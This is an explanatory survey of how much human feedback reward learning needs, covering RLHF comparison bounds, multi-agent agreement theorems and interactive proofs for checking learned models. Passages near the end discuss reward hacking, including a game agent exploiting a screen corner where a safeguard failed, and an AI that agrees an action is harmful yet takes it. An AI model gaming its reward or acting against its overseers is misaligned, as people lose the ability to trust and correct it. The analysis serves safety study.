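The theorem therefore doesn't establish a specific amount of oversight that is needed. A designer might resolve the ambiguity with one correct assumption made before the first query, whereas a million demonstrations of a task could leave it unresolved. If the designer's assumptions leave N possible rewards and make the overseer's yes-or-no answers trustworthy, the counting bound of log₂ N answers applies, so choosing between R and −R takes one answer. Without an assumption that connects the answers to what the overseer wants, no number of answers is enough.

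## Learning a reward from a person's comparisons

Most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write down a reward function. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a person therefore compares pairs of responses from an AI system, and developers fit a *reward model*, a program that scores responses, to the person's choices. The developers then train the system to produce high-scoring responses.

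The choices are informative only if something connects them to what the person wants. The usual assumption is the *Bradley–Terry model* of 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses. The formula is the Boltzmann-rational model with two options and β = 1. Responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response wins 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. The formula therefore allows for unreliable answers, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out.

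Suppose a person prefers A to B in 73 of 100 comparisons and B to C in 88 of 100. The gap in reward between A and B is ln(73/27) ≈ 1, and the gap between B and C is ln(88/12) ≈ 2. If C has a reward of 0, B has 2 and A has 3, so A should beat C about 95 times in 100. If A wins only 90 times, no rewards fit all three results exactly. Developers then use the rewards that make the observed choices most probable, a method called *maximum likelihood*. With those rewards, the expected number of wins is 70 for A over B, 85 for B over C and 93 for A over C, compared with the observed 73, 88 and 90.

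Comparisons reveal only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change a person's answers. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) notes that the comparisons must also link all the options, at least indirectly. If people compare A only with B and C only with D, no number of answers shows whether A is better than C.

### What one answer is worth

A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, and much less if the responses are nearly equal. If a person picks the better response 51% of the time, each choice gives about 0.0003 bits about which one is better, so it takes about 3,500 choices to get one bit.

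A ranking can carry more information than a single comparison. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so ranking them gives up to 4.6 bits. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) cites advice against asking people to rank more than seven options, which limits a ranking to 12.3 bits. Developers often split a ranking of four into six pairs, but together the pairs still carry at most 4.6 bits. Zhu and colleagues prove that with enough data, fitting whole rankings gives more accurate rewards than fitting the pairs.

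Early systems used little feedback by this measure. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, learned its reward from rankings of four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Even if every ranking had covered nine responses, the rankings together would have carried at most 76 kilobytes of information. Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023. These figures don't show how much human feedback current systems use.

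### Near-identical rewards

A reward model has to predict people's choices between new responses. Zhu and colleagues study rewards that are weighted sums of d known features of the prompt and response. The features usually come from a language model with its last layer removed, and the d weights have to be learned from people's comparisons.

The number of comparisons needed is on the order of d/ε², where ε is the average reward the system may lose by choosing worse responses. Suppose there are d equally common kinds of prompt, each with two responses. For each kind, a coin toss decides which response is better, and the better one always earns g more reward, where g is small. The person picks the better response with a probability of about 1/2 + g/4. As with the slightly biased coins in active learning, the system has to learn which response is better for each kind separately, which takes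 on the order of 1/g² comparisons per kind. With fewer comparisons, it chooses the worse response for a fixed share of the kinds and loses g on each.

Suppose d = 100, ε = 0.01 and the gap is 0.04. The person then picks the better response 51% of the time, and a system that is wrong about a quarter of the kinds loses 0.01 on average. Being right three times in four takes about 1,140 comparisons per kind, or 114,000 in all. The formula d/ε² gives a million because it leaves out constants.

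Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of this form. If d is more than 6 and n is large enough, every method that learns from n comparisons has a problem on which it loses at least:

C · Λ · √(d/n)

Here C is a constant and Λ, which must be at least 2, limits how poorly the comparisons may cover the best policy's responses. To lose at most ε, a method therefore needs on the order of Λ²d/ε² comparisons, so doubling Λ quadruples the number needed.

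### Coverage and the range of rewards

Plain maximum likelihood can fail when the comparisons cover some responses poorly. Suppose 999 comparisons are between A and B, and one is between A and C. If C wins, maximum likelihood gives C the highest reward the model allows, and the system always chooses C. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which this method has an expected loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons people make. A *pessimistic* version scores each policy by the lowest reward that is still plausible given the data. Its loss on the same problem shrinks like 1/√n, and in general its loss matches their lower bound up to factors that don't depend on n or d.

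Large reward gaps also make answers less informative, because the better response almost always wins. In Zhu and colleagues' guarantee, raising the limit on reward size from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons by about 870.

Choosing better pairs of responses to compare can avoid most of this. Suppose a poor response has a reward of 0, a good one 8 and the best one 10. A person would prefer the poor response to the good one about once in 3,000 comparisons, and to the best one about once in 22,000, so it takes thousands of comparisons with the poor response to tell which of the other two is better. If the person compares those two directly, they prefer the best one 88% of the time, and a handful of comparisons is enough.

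*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to systems that gather comparisons during training. Earlier guarantees for such systems required a number of comparisons that grew exponentially with the range of rewards, and some researchers had conjectured that this was unavoidable. The paper's method periodically replaces the policy that supplies the opposing responses with an improved one, and its guarantee requires a number that grows only polynomially with the range.

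Choosing which comparisons to ask for can reduce the number needed without changing how that number depends on ε. The method in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) has a loss of order 1/√T after T comparisons, so it still needs on the order of 1/ε² comparisons to reach a loss of ε. An earlier method's loss was proportional to a factor κ, which can grow exponentially with the size of the problem's parameters. The new method's loss is proportional to √κ, so if κ is 150, its guarantee requires 150 times fewer comparisons. In tests with two small language models, the method also did better than choosing comparisons at random.

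### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the trained system's behaviour moves away from that of the starting model. The system then maximises:

average reward − (1/η) × distance from the starting policy

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A larger η means a weaker penalty. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove that when people give ratings, the number needed in the worst case is at least on the order of:

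min(η/ε, 1/ε²) × log N

N measures how many distinct rewards are possible. The paper reports matching lower bounds for comparisons. With η = 10 and ε = 0.001, the first term is 10,000 and the second is a million, so the penalty may reduce the number of comparisons needed by a factor of 100.

The penalty reduces the number of answers needed because it makes the best policy change smoothly with the reward. A small error in the reward then shifts the probabilities of the responses only slightly. Close to the best policy, small shifts do little harm, so the loss is proportional to the square of the error. Without the penalty, a tiny error about two nearly equal responses can switch the system completely from one to the other, and the loss is proportional to the error itself. With the penalty and η equal to 10, an error of 0.01 in the reward keeps the loss to about 0.001, and learning the reward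 that accurately takes on the order of 10,000 answers.

Zhao and colleagues achieve the 1/ε rate only if the starting policy covers the possible responses well. Their upper bound is on the order of max(η²D², η/ε) × log N, where D measures how poor the coverage is. In the example, the two terms are equal when D = 10, but when D = 100 the first term is a million and the saving disappears. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) also proves a 1/ε guarantee for comparisons, but the guarantee contains the factor e^(2η+1), which exceeds a billion when η is 10.

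The penalty also changes the goal, so ε now measures the loss compared with the best policy under the penalty. That policy may give people much less of what they want than the best policy overall.

### Comparisons or ratings

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) shows that under standard models the errors from comparisons and from ratings shrink at the same rate, apart from constants. This holds even though a rating on a scale seems to contain more information than a choice between two options.

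*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that act over time. Its method keeps a list of rewards that fit the person's answers so far and asks a new question only when these rewards disagree about something the agent has just done. The agent needs no more practice than it would with direct rewards. The number of human answers is on the order of d²/(α²g²) and doesn't grow with the amount of practice. Here α is the smallest slope of the curve that relates reward gaps to choices, and g is the reward error the learning algorithm can tolerate.

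If α is zero, comparisons may not determine the best policy. This can happen when a person always picks the better option. For example, if someone always prefers a cure to partial relief and partial relief to no effect, their choices don't show whether they would prefer certain partial relief to a 50% chance of a cure. If they sometimes made mistakes, and those mistakes followed the Bradley–Terry model, we could work out the answer from their choices, because the frequency of mistakes depends on the difference in reward between the options. Wang and colleagues prove that comparisons may also fail to determine the best policy if nobody knows how differences in reward translate into choices.

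Some developers collect ratings and turn them into comparisons. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines when this helps. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, neither using the ratings directly nor converting them is always better. In the paper's model, each prompt can shift the ratings of all its responses equally, for example because raters are harsher on medical questions. Subtracting one rating from another removes the shift but also removes information. If the features of responses to the same prompt barely differ, the remaining differences may be too small to estimate the weights well.

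### Rewards that no amount of feedback can teach

All these bounds assume that the class of possible rewards is limited. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask which classes a system can learn at all. In their model, every response is either good or bad. A fixed language model writes k responses to each prompt, and the system has to pick a good one. It learns from m earlier prompts, each with k responses correctly labeled good or bad.

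Hanneke and colleagues prove that a system can learn a class of rewards if and only if the class's *alignment dimension* is finite. This dimension is the size of the largest collection of response pairs that the class *shatters*. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, and the class shatters a collection if it contains a matching reward for every way of labelling one response in each pair good and the other bad.

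A counting argument proves that an infinite alignment dimension rules out learning. With 1,000 prompts and four responses to each, the feedback covers at most 4,000 pairs. If the class shatters 64,000 equally likely pairs, then at least three quarters of the time all four responses to a new prompt come from pairs the feedback never covered. The system can then only guess, and it picks a bad response half the time, so its overall error rate is at least 3/8 on average. More feedback would lower the error on this collection of pairs, but a class with infinite alignment dimension also shatters larger collections, so for any amount of feedback there is one large enough to keep the error this high.

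The alignment dimension can be far smaller than the VC dimension. Suppose each prompt has two possible responses. The first is good under every reward in the class, and the second may be good or bad. Learning, for every prompt, whether the second response is good would take infinitely many labels, so the VC dimension is infinite. Now suppose the k responses the system chooses from include a good one. The system can pick the first response if it is among them and the second otherwise, since the second must then be good. It needs no feedback, so the alignment dimension is zero.

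When the alignment dimension is finite, the exact amount of feedback needed is unknown. If half the language model's responses are good, six responses per prompt are enough for an error rate of 1/8. For a class of dimension d, the lower bound is then d/144 prompts, while the method proven to work needs on the order of 288d, ignoring constants and logarithms. Hanneke and colleagues leave noisy comparisons of responses with many levels of quality as an open problem.

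### Errors that every answer shares

More comparisons reduce the effect of random mistakes, but they can't correct a mistake that people make consistently. Suppose an AI system can answer medical questions in a confident or a cautious style. In one world, the confident answers are better, and raters correctly choose them 70% of the time. In another, the cautious answers are better, but the confident tone misleads raters, who again choose the confident answers 70% of the time.

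The choices have exactly the same distribution in both worlds, so no number of them can help the system tell the worlds apart. If using the worse style gives a loss of 1, the system's average loss is at least 0.5 in at least one of the worlds, as in the Heaven or Hell problem.

A different kind of evidence can settle the question quickly. If doctors who check the facts identify the better style 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority view among three doctors is right 97% of the time. Someone still has to decide that the doctors' judgement should count for more than the raters'.

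Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, derives a bound for biased feedback that contains an exponential. On a share α of prompts, the person picks the truly better response with probability 1/2 + b in one world and 1/2 − b in the other. Gaikwad proves that with n queries, the loss in at least one world is at least:

(γ/4) · e^(−nακ)

Here γ is the loss from using the wrong world's policy and κ is about 8b². The exponent is negative, so the guaranteed loss falls very quickly as n grows, and the formula doesn't mean that exponentially many queries are necessary. With α = 1% and b = 0.1, the guaranteed loss drops below 1% of γ after about 4,000 queries.

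This result assumes that the person's answers are distributed differently in the two worlds, but in Gaikwad's simulated example the distribution is the same. Each prompt has only two responses, and on the affected prompts the better one in the first world is the worse one in the second. A person who picks the better response 60% of the time in the first world and 40% of the time in the second therefore picks the same response 60% of the time in both, so no number of comparisons is enough to tell the worlds apart. Gaikwad suggests flagging the affected prompts and taking a majority vote on them, but the vote comes out the same way in both worlds. It would help only if someone already knew which responses were better.

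If the answers differ between the worlds, the system has to deal with ordinary noise, and the number of answers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the target accuracy. Neither case requires exponentially many answers.

### Feedback as a narrow channel

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats the person as a communication channel. What the person wants shapes an internal judgement, which in turn shapes the answer, and each stage can pass on only a limited amount of information. Suppose there are M equally likely targets, and acting on the wrong one costs 1 while acting on the right one costs nothing. Using Fano's inequality, Cao shows that the average loss is at least:

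1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M

C is the number of bits one answer can carry. With 1,024 targets and one-bit answers, the loss is at least 0.8. The formula doesn't include the number of answers, and Cao concludes that "adding labels alone cannot cross the bound".

The formula leaves out the number of answers because, in Cao's model, each answer is about a new target, and the system must act on that answer alone. This may describe a user who types one ambiguous request and leaves, but it doesn't describe a person who answers many questions about the same lasting wish. With such a person, ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers can be enough to identify one target among 1,024.

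More answers do stop helping if the person's judgement loses the same information every time. Someone who can't tell a correct proof from a subtly flawed one won't reveal which is correct, however many times they compare the two. Here the floor comes from a repeated error, as in the medical example, and not from how little information each answer carries.

### Labels made by a model

Developers can also let an AI system make the comparisons. Cui and colleagues, for example, built pairs for a reward model from numerical ratings by GPT-4, as Lee and colleagues describe. Such labels can be cheap and plentiful, but information theory limits what they can contain. The *data processing inequality*, which Cao applies to human judgement, implies:

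I(wishes; labels) ≤ I(wishes; everything the model was given)

I(X; Y) is the amount of information that Y provides about X. The right-hand side covers the model's training text, its instructions and any human answers it has received. The model's labels together can't contain more information about a person's wishes than those sources do, however many labels it produces.

Suppose a user wants British spelling but has never mentioned it, and nothing else the model has received hints at it. A million labels from the model then provide no information about this preference. If the user writes one sentence asking for British spelling, the model can use it to label a million pairs of responses, and those labels pass the information in that sentence on to the reward model.

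The model may not need a new sentence describing widely shared wishes, because its training text already covers them. A reward model with less training can learn much about these wishes from the model's labels, so AI feedback can replace many human answers.

A model can also gather new facts about the responses. If a user wants a program that works, a model that runs the program may judge it better than a person who only reads it. But the preference for a working program still has to come from a person.

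If the labelling model consistently prefers long answers, producing more labels won't remove that bias. People can look for such biases by judging a random sample of the pairs the model labelled. With about 400 pairs, they can estimate the model's rate of agreement with them to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, whether the model has labelled ten thousand pairs or ten million.

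## Agreement between people and AI systems on many objectives

The bounds on reward learning assume one person, or one set of wishes, to learn from. But a chatbot's developers have several objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy, and employ many raters who may disagree about each. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats alignment as the problem of getting all these people and AI systems to approximately agree on every objective. It extends a theorem about two people discussing a single question, and measures how much the participants have to communicate to reach agreement.

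### How long two people need to talk

Suppose two honest people update their probabilities perfectly when they learn something new. They have a *common prior*, which means that they would give every possibility the same probability if they had the same information. They have different private evidence, but each knows the other's current estimate of an event's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that their estimates must then be equal, even if neither knows what the other's evidence is.

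Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* gives an example in which Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 and Bob thinks there is a 5% chance. After telling Bob her estimate, Alice should expect his next one to be 90% on average. Bob may know something that moves him to 85% or 95%, but if Alice expected his evidence to lower the figure on average, she should already have lowered her own.

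Aaronson proved that such conversations need not be absurdly long. He had suspected that they might, which would explain why real people go on disagreeing. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns announcing their estimates, and at some point the listener's new estimate still differs from the speaker's by more than ε with probability at least δ. The new estimate equals the speaker's on average, so a gap of this size raises the average squared estimate by at least δε². Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the average square cannot exceed 1, and the disagreement can last for at most 1/(δε²) messages. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 200,000 messages, however many facts Alice and Bob know. Messages of two bits each are enough if the number of messages can grow by a constant factor.

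The true requirement may be far lower. Aaronson's best proven lower bound for every possible conversation is on the order of log(1/ε), or about seven bits for ε = 0.01. In some cases, though, taking turns to announce estimates needs almost 1/ε² bits.

### Many objectives and many agents

In Nayebi's model there are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Objective j gives each possible state of the world a score f_j between 0 and 1. There are D states, and each agent has private information about which one is the true state. Unlike Alice and Bob, the agents may start with different priors. They succeed if, for every objective j and every pair of agents i and k:

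Pr(|E_i[f_j] − E_k[f_j]| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

Here E_i[f_j] is the score that agent i expects after the conversation. The general lower bound is that there exist objectives, state spaces and priors for which any protocol (a set of rules for who sends what) must exchange at least this many bits:

Ω(M N² log(1/ε))

The symbol Ω means "at least a constant times". If the tolerance varies between objectives, ε is the smallest tolerance. The bound is information-theoretic, since the agents have unlimited computing power and communicate honestly and without error.

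Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, contains the full proof. The proof uses M non-overlapping copies of Aaronson's two-person problem, one for each objective, so that communication about one objective reveals nothing about the others. Each pair of agents needs on the order of log(1/ε) bits to agree on each copy. The proof sums this over all N(N − 1)/2 pairs and all M copies.

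If two raters and one AI system have three objectives and ε is 0.01, then M = N = 3 and log₂(1/ε) is about 6.6. The formula gives 3 × 9 × 6.6, or about 180 bits, which is less than a short sentence of text contains. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this figure, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it.

The total includes bits sent by the AI systems, so it doesn't directly measure human effort. For one person and one AI system, agreeing on 1,000 objectives takes about 6,600 bits if we count the pair once. If the person supplies half of those bits as yes-or-no answers, at ten seconds each, the work takes about nine hours. A million objectives would take the person more than four years of full-time work. The work becomes infeasible only when M, the number of objectives, is astronomically large, as it would be with a separate objective for every state of a complicated world.

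The N² factor is doubtful, because adding up the pairs assumes that each message can help only one pair, when agents can share a message. Suppose 100 agents have a common prior, as they do in the proof, and each has 20 bits of private information about an objective. Everyone can send those 20 bits to one agent, who works out the expected score and sends it back, rounded to the nearest 0.01, in seven bits. All of them then agree after about 2,700 bits, while N² log₂(1/ε) is about 66,000 for ε = 0.01. The number of bits this method needs is proportional to N, so quadratic growth is possible only if each agent's private information also grows with the number of agents. It may not be possible even then, because Aaronson's upper bound for N agents with a common prior is also proportional to N when they communicate through a hub.

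### How close the algorithm comes

Nayebi also gives an algorithm that always reaches agreement. The agents take one objective at a time and announce their expected scores, which lets them rule out states. They continue until a program can find a single prior that fits everything they now believe. They then adopt this prior and follow Aaronson's procedure. The number of messages is at most on the order of:

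M N² D + M³ N⁷/(ε²δ²)

The first term covers finding a common prior, and the second covers reaching agreement once the agents have one. N is raised to the seventh power partly because the analysis allows for the slowest network, a ring in which each agent can talk only to its neighbours.

A stronger lower bound also includes D, but it covers only protocols that meet two conditions. The agents must build a common prior by a method due to Hellman and Samet, and no single bit may change the relative probability of a message under two states by more than a fixed factor. The bound also depends on ν, the distance between two agents' priors. If one agent gives a possibility a 75% chance and another gives it 50%, ν is 0.5.

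The table applies all three formulas to the example with three agents and three objectives, using D = 1,000, ν = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. It leaves out constants.

| Result | Protocols covered | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General lower bound | All | M N² log(1/ε) | 180 bits |
| Stronger lower bound | Those that build a common prior in small steps | M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) | 13,700 bits |
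| Upper bound | Nayebi's algorithm | M N² D + M³ N⁷/(ε²δ²) | 236 billion messages |

Nayebi describes the bounds as closely matched up to polynomial terms, but here those terms separate the general lower bound from the algorithm by a factor of more than a billion. The match is much better above about nine billion states, where the first term of the upper bound is the larger one and grows with D at the same rate as the stronger lower bound. A state space that large isn't unusual, since 34 yes-or-no features already give 17 billion states. But nobody has proved that growth with D is unavoidable. With a common prior, Aaronson's bound doesn't depend on D, and agents with different priors might find a way to agree on the scores without first agreeing on the probability of each state.

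### Agents that learn by sampling

Real people and AI systems can't calculate expectations over billions of states. Nayebi therefore also studies agents that can only score a given state and draw random samples from one another's beliefs. To interpret a message, an agent has to estimate what the other would have said in many different states, and that estimate depends on how the other interpreted the previous message. The samples form a tree that branches again with every message. With ε = 0.01, each branching multiplies the number of samples by at least 4,000, so three messages take about 64 billion samples.

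Nayebi's result guarantees that two agents with a common prior, one objective and a tolerance of one half will agree within a number of steps that is about 19 trillion digits long. This is an upper bound, so a better method might need very few steps.

The sampling method also has a lower bound, which resembles the rule of three for rare failures. If two agents' beliefs differ only about a state with probability around ν, they need on the order of 1/ν samples to be likely to encounter it. Nayebi sets this probability at about e^−D, so the number of samples grows exponentially with D and reaches about 485 million at D = 20.

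The exponential comes from how rare the state is, not from the number of states. The same argument would work with two states if one of them had a probability of one in 485 million. The disagreement also hardly affects the expected scores, because two priors that differ by ν give expected scores that differ by at most ν. The agents therefore already agree to within 0.01 before they take any private information into account. They need the extra samples only if ε is tiny. ε may have to be tiny, because all ordinary harms may fall within a range of one millionth on a scale from 0 to 1 that includes a catastrophe.

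Nayebi concludes that "reward hacking is globally inevitable". *Reward hacking* means earning a high score in a way that the designers didn't want, and "globally" means across the whole state space. With limited samples and a large enough space, people can't check the reward everywhere, so it may be wrong in some rare state they missed. The theorem supports this for the worst case, but it doesn't show that a particular system will reach such a state or that the error there will favour bad behaviour.

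However, training can make both more likely, because a system that searches for high scores tends to exploit errors that raise them. The Road Runner agent, for example, learned to go to the corner of the screen where the Blocker failed. A state that is rare in a random sample can therefore become common once a system learns that reaching it raises the score.

### Does every objective need its own conversation?

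The lower bound is proportional to M because the objectives in the proof have nothing in common, but human values overlap a good deal. Suppose 1,000 objectives are all weighted averages of ten underlying considerations, such as physical harm and consent, and everyone knows the weights. The expected value of a weighted average is the weighted average of the expected values. Agents who agree to within ε on the ten considerations, with a failure probability of δ/10 for each, therefore also agree to within ε on all 1,000 objectives. The effective M is then 10, and the bound falls by a factor of 100.

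The overseer may not have to supply all of the remaining bits either, because the lower bound applies to the total, which includes whatever a language model has already learned about people's wishes from its training text.

Nayebi summarizes the result as showing that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable". This follows only if the number of independent objectives, M, is enormous. The theorem can't establish that because it takes M as an input, and how far human values can be compressed into fewer objectives is an empirical question.

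### Agreement without alignment

People and an AI system can agree completely and still not know something they could have worked out together. Suppose a patient is allergic to one of two drugs. The doctor knows which drug the patient is allergic to, and the AI system knows which one is in the syringe. If all combinations are equally likely, each of them gives the injection a 50% chance of being safe. Their estimates match exactly before they communicate, so they meet the criterion, although one bit of information from either would have let the other work out whether the injection was safe.

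*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) proves that agreement implies accuracy under a condition called *rectangle substitutes*. Roughly, each agent's information must become less useful as more of the other's is known. The doctor and the AI system don't meet this condition, since each one's information is worthless without the other's. When the condition holds, the agents can become accurate to within ε by exchanging on the order of log(1/ε) bits.

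Reaching agreement can also require more communication than reaching a good decision. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies two agents who announce what they think is the best action until they agree. In some problems that a short conversation could solve, they may exchange arbitrarily many bits before agreeing. A lower bound on the communication needed for agreement therefore does not always apply to useful cooperation.

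Two parties can agree on an expected score but disagree about risk. A person may believe that a system always scores 0.99 for safety, while the system estimates that it scores 1 in 99% of cases and 0 in the rest. Both expect an average of 0.99, but only the system's estimate includes a 1% chance of disaster. Nayebi points out that an objective can be defined to track a rare event, or whether a given action is the best one, but each such objective adds to M.

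The larger limitation is that the model covers differences in belief but not in motive. All agents use the same scores for each objective and differ only in what they believe about the state of the world. An AI system might agree with its overseer that an action would score 0.02 for harmlessness and take it anyway. People who accept the same facts but disagree about what is good don't fit the model easily either, unless the "state" includes the right answer to the moral question. The criterion also requires every pair of people to agree with each other, although democracies function without such agreement.

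### Aiming oversight at the dangerous cases

Based on the bounds, Nayebi advises developers to reduce M and D by agreeing on a few objectives and concentrating oversight on "safety-critical slices" of the state space. They would use adversarial tests to look for failures in those slices and set a separate ε and δ for each one. In a talk in June 2026, Nayebi suggested small sets of values for particular uses, such as a coding agent, or a set that almost everyone could accept. The main candidate is *corrigibility*, meaning that an agent doesn't resist correction or shutdown.

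This is sensible advice even if the quadratic factor is wrong and human values turn out to be compressible. In the example with three agents, restricting attention to 1,000 critical states out of 17 billion cuts the number of messages needed to find a common prior from about 460 billion to 27,000. The bounds don't include the work of choosing those 1,000 states, though, which requires someone to know which states are dangerous before the agents start exchanging messages. The designers of the Road Runner Blocker didn't know about the corner of the screen until the agent had found it.

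## Checking a learned model with an untrusted helper

The agents in Nayebi's model communicate honestly, but an AI system that helps its overseers might not. Complexity theorists study this situation with *interactive proofs*, in which a powerful *prover* tries to convince a weaker checker that a claim is true. The checker asks questions that depend on coin tosses the prover can't predict. A good protocol is *complete*, meaning that an honest prover almost always convinces the checker of a true claim. It is also *sound*, meaning that any prover, however powerful, has at most a small chance of convincing the checker of a false claim.

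Suppose Ana says that two paint cards are different shades of green, but Ben can't see any difference. Ben holds the cards behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks Ana whether he swapped them. If the shades differ, Ana is right every time. If they are identical, she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. So after 20 right answers, Ben can be almost certain that the shades differ, even though he still can't see the difference.

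*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) cites the theorem IP = PSPACE as an example of how much interaction can help. Under this theorem, a checker with a modest amount of time can verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, even if solving it would take far too long. The theorem applies when the checker can read the whole problem, but someone checking a learned model can't read all the data the model will ever be given and has to rely on a sample that people have labelled.

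### Nearly the best in its class

*Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) describes a seller who claims to have collected good data and trained a good model. A buyer tries the model and finds it is right 80% of the time. About 400 labelled examples are enough to measure this accuracy to within four percentage points, but they don't show whether another model could have reached 95%.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, turn this into a precise problem. The prover proposes a model, and the checker has some labelled examples of its own. The checker may accept the model only if:

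error of the model ≤ lowest error in the class + ε

If the prover is honest, the checker must, with probability at least 1 − δ, accept a model that meets this standard. With any other prover, the probability that the checker accepts a model that fails the standard must be at most δ. A dishonest prover can still waste the checker's time by leaving it with no model.

Checking is easy if some model in the class makes no mistakes. By the rule of three, about 3/ε labels without an error are enough to accept the proposed model, however complicated the class is. With ε = 0.01, that is 300 labels. Learning from random examples takes on the order of d/ε labels, where d is the VC dimension, or a million when d is 10,000. When every model makes some mistakes, the prover also has to show that no other model in the class does much better.

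### Proving that no model does better

Suppose again that a program scores messages from 0 to 1 and a filter removes every message above some cut-off. The prover claims that 10% of all messages score below 0.4 but should be removed, and that another 10% score above 0.6 but should be kept. A cut-off of 0.4 or higher wrongly keeps the whole first group, and a cut-off of 0.6 or lower wrongly removes the whole second group. Every cut-off falls in at least one of these ranges, so its error rate is at least 10%. The checker only has to confirm the two percentages, and about 400 labels are enough to estimate each to within three percentage points.

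Goldwasser and colleagues call such a claim a *certificate of loss*. The error it proves unavoidable may be only half the true minimum. If no cut-off does better than 0.5, which gets both groups wrong, the lowest possible error is at least 20%, twice what the certificate shows. The checker can therefore guarantee only that the accepted model's error is at most about twice the lowest in the class.

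For a single cut-off, the prover doesn't reduce the number of labels the checker needs, because checking the cut-off takes about as many labels as learning it. The prover does reduce the number when a filter has d separate cut-offs, for example one for each of d languages. The prover then sends d certificates, which state the shares of messages in 2d groups. Estimating each share separately would take on the order of d labels, as learning does. The checker needs only about √d labels, because it only has to test whether the list as a whole is roughly right.

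The checker can do this by counting pairs of messages that fall in the same group. Suppose the prover claims that 10,000 groups are equally common. Among 500 random messages there are about 125,000 pairs, so about 12 pairs should share a group. If half of the groups are empty and the rest are twice as common, about 25 pairs should. A sample of 500 is usually enough to expose the false claim, although it leaves at least 95% of the groups unseen. Without the prover's list, the checker would have no claim to test. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that estimating the lowest error in this class without help takes at least on the order of d/log d labels.

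### The case of d = 10,000

*PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2023) removed the factor of two and extended the method to rules that answer "yes" on any d intervals of a line. The prover divides the line into about d/ε pieces with equal shares of the messages and describes how people label the messages in each piece. The checker tests this description against its own sample and, if it passes, can use it to work out how well the best rule does. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) reduced the number of labels slightly further.

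The table gives the number of trusted labels for d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants.

| Task | Formula | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without a prover | d/ε² | 1 million |
| Checking d cut-offs, 2020 protocol | √d · log d/ε⁶ | 920 million |
| Checking d intervals, 2023 protocol | √d/ε^2.5 | 32,000 |
| Checking d intervals, 2026 protocol | √d/ε² | 10,000 |
| Lower bound for checking any class | √d/ε² | 10,000 |

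At ten seconds per label, a million labels take about 2,800 hours, and 10,000 take about 28 hours. The 2020 guarantee is worse than learning at this size because of its ε⁶ factor, which Goldwasser and colleagues already believed could be improved to ε².

### A floor that no prover removes

Mutreja and Shafer also proved the table's lower bound, which holds for every class with VC dimension d. Before their proof, it seemed possible that some classes needed only about log d labels.

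Suppose there are 10,000 equally common kinds of message, and the class can produce every pattern of answers on them. In the "coin-toss" world, every label is random, so every model is wrong half the time. In the "leaning" world, people choose one answer 60% of the time for each kind of message, with the favored answer set by a coin toss. The best model in that world is wrong only 40% of the time. An honest prover in the coin-toss world must be able to get some model accepted. A dishonest prover in the leaning world can send exactly the same messages, so the checker can distinguish the two worlds only by using its own labels.

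One label on each kind of message can't distinguish the two worlds, because it looks like a coin toss in both. Two labels on the same kind agree 50% of the time in the coin-toss world and 52% in the leaning world. Telling these rates apart with 95% confidence takes about 6,800 pairs, and the checker needs about 11,600 random labels to get that many. Limiting the prover's computing power wouldn't help, since the dishonest prover only has to toss coins and follow the honest prover's instructions.

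Constants also affect the saving in this example. To come within five percentage points of the best model in the leaning world, a learner must get three quarters of the kinds right. That takes about 11 labels for each kind, or 110,000 in total. The prover can therefore save a factor of about ten, rather than the factor of 100 in the table.

### Classes that are as hard to check as to learn

For some classes, a prover saves almost nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues construct such a class with 2d² inputs, all correctly labeled "yes". Every model in the class wrongly answers "no" on exactly half of them, so the best model is the one whose mistakes fall on the rarest inputs.

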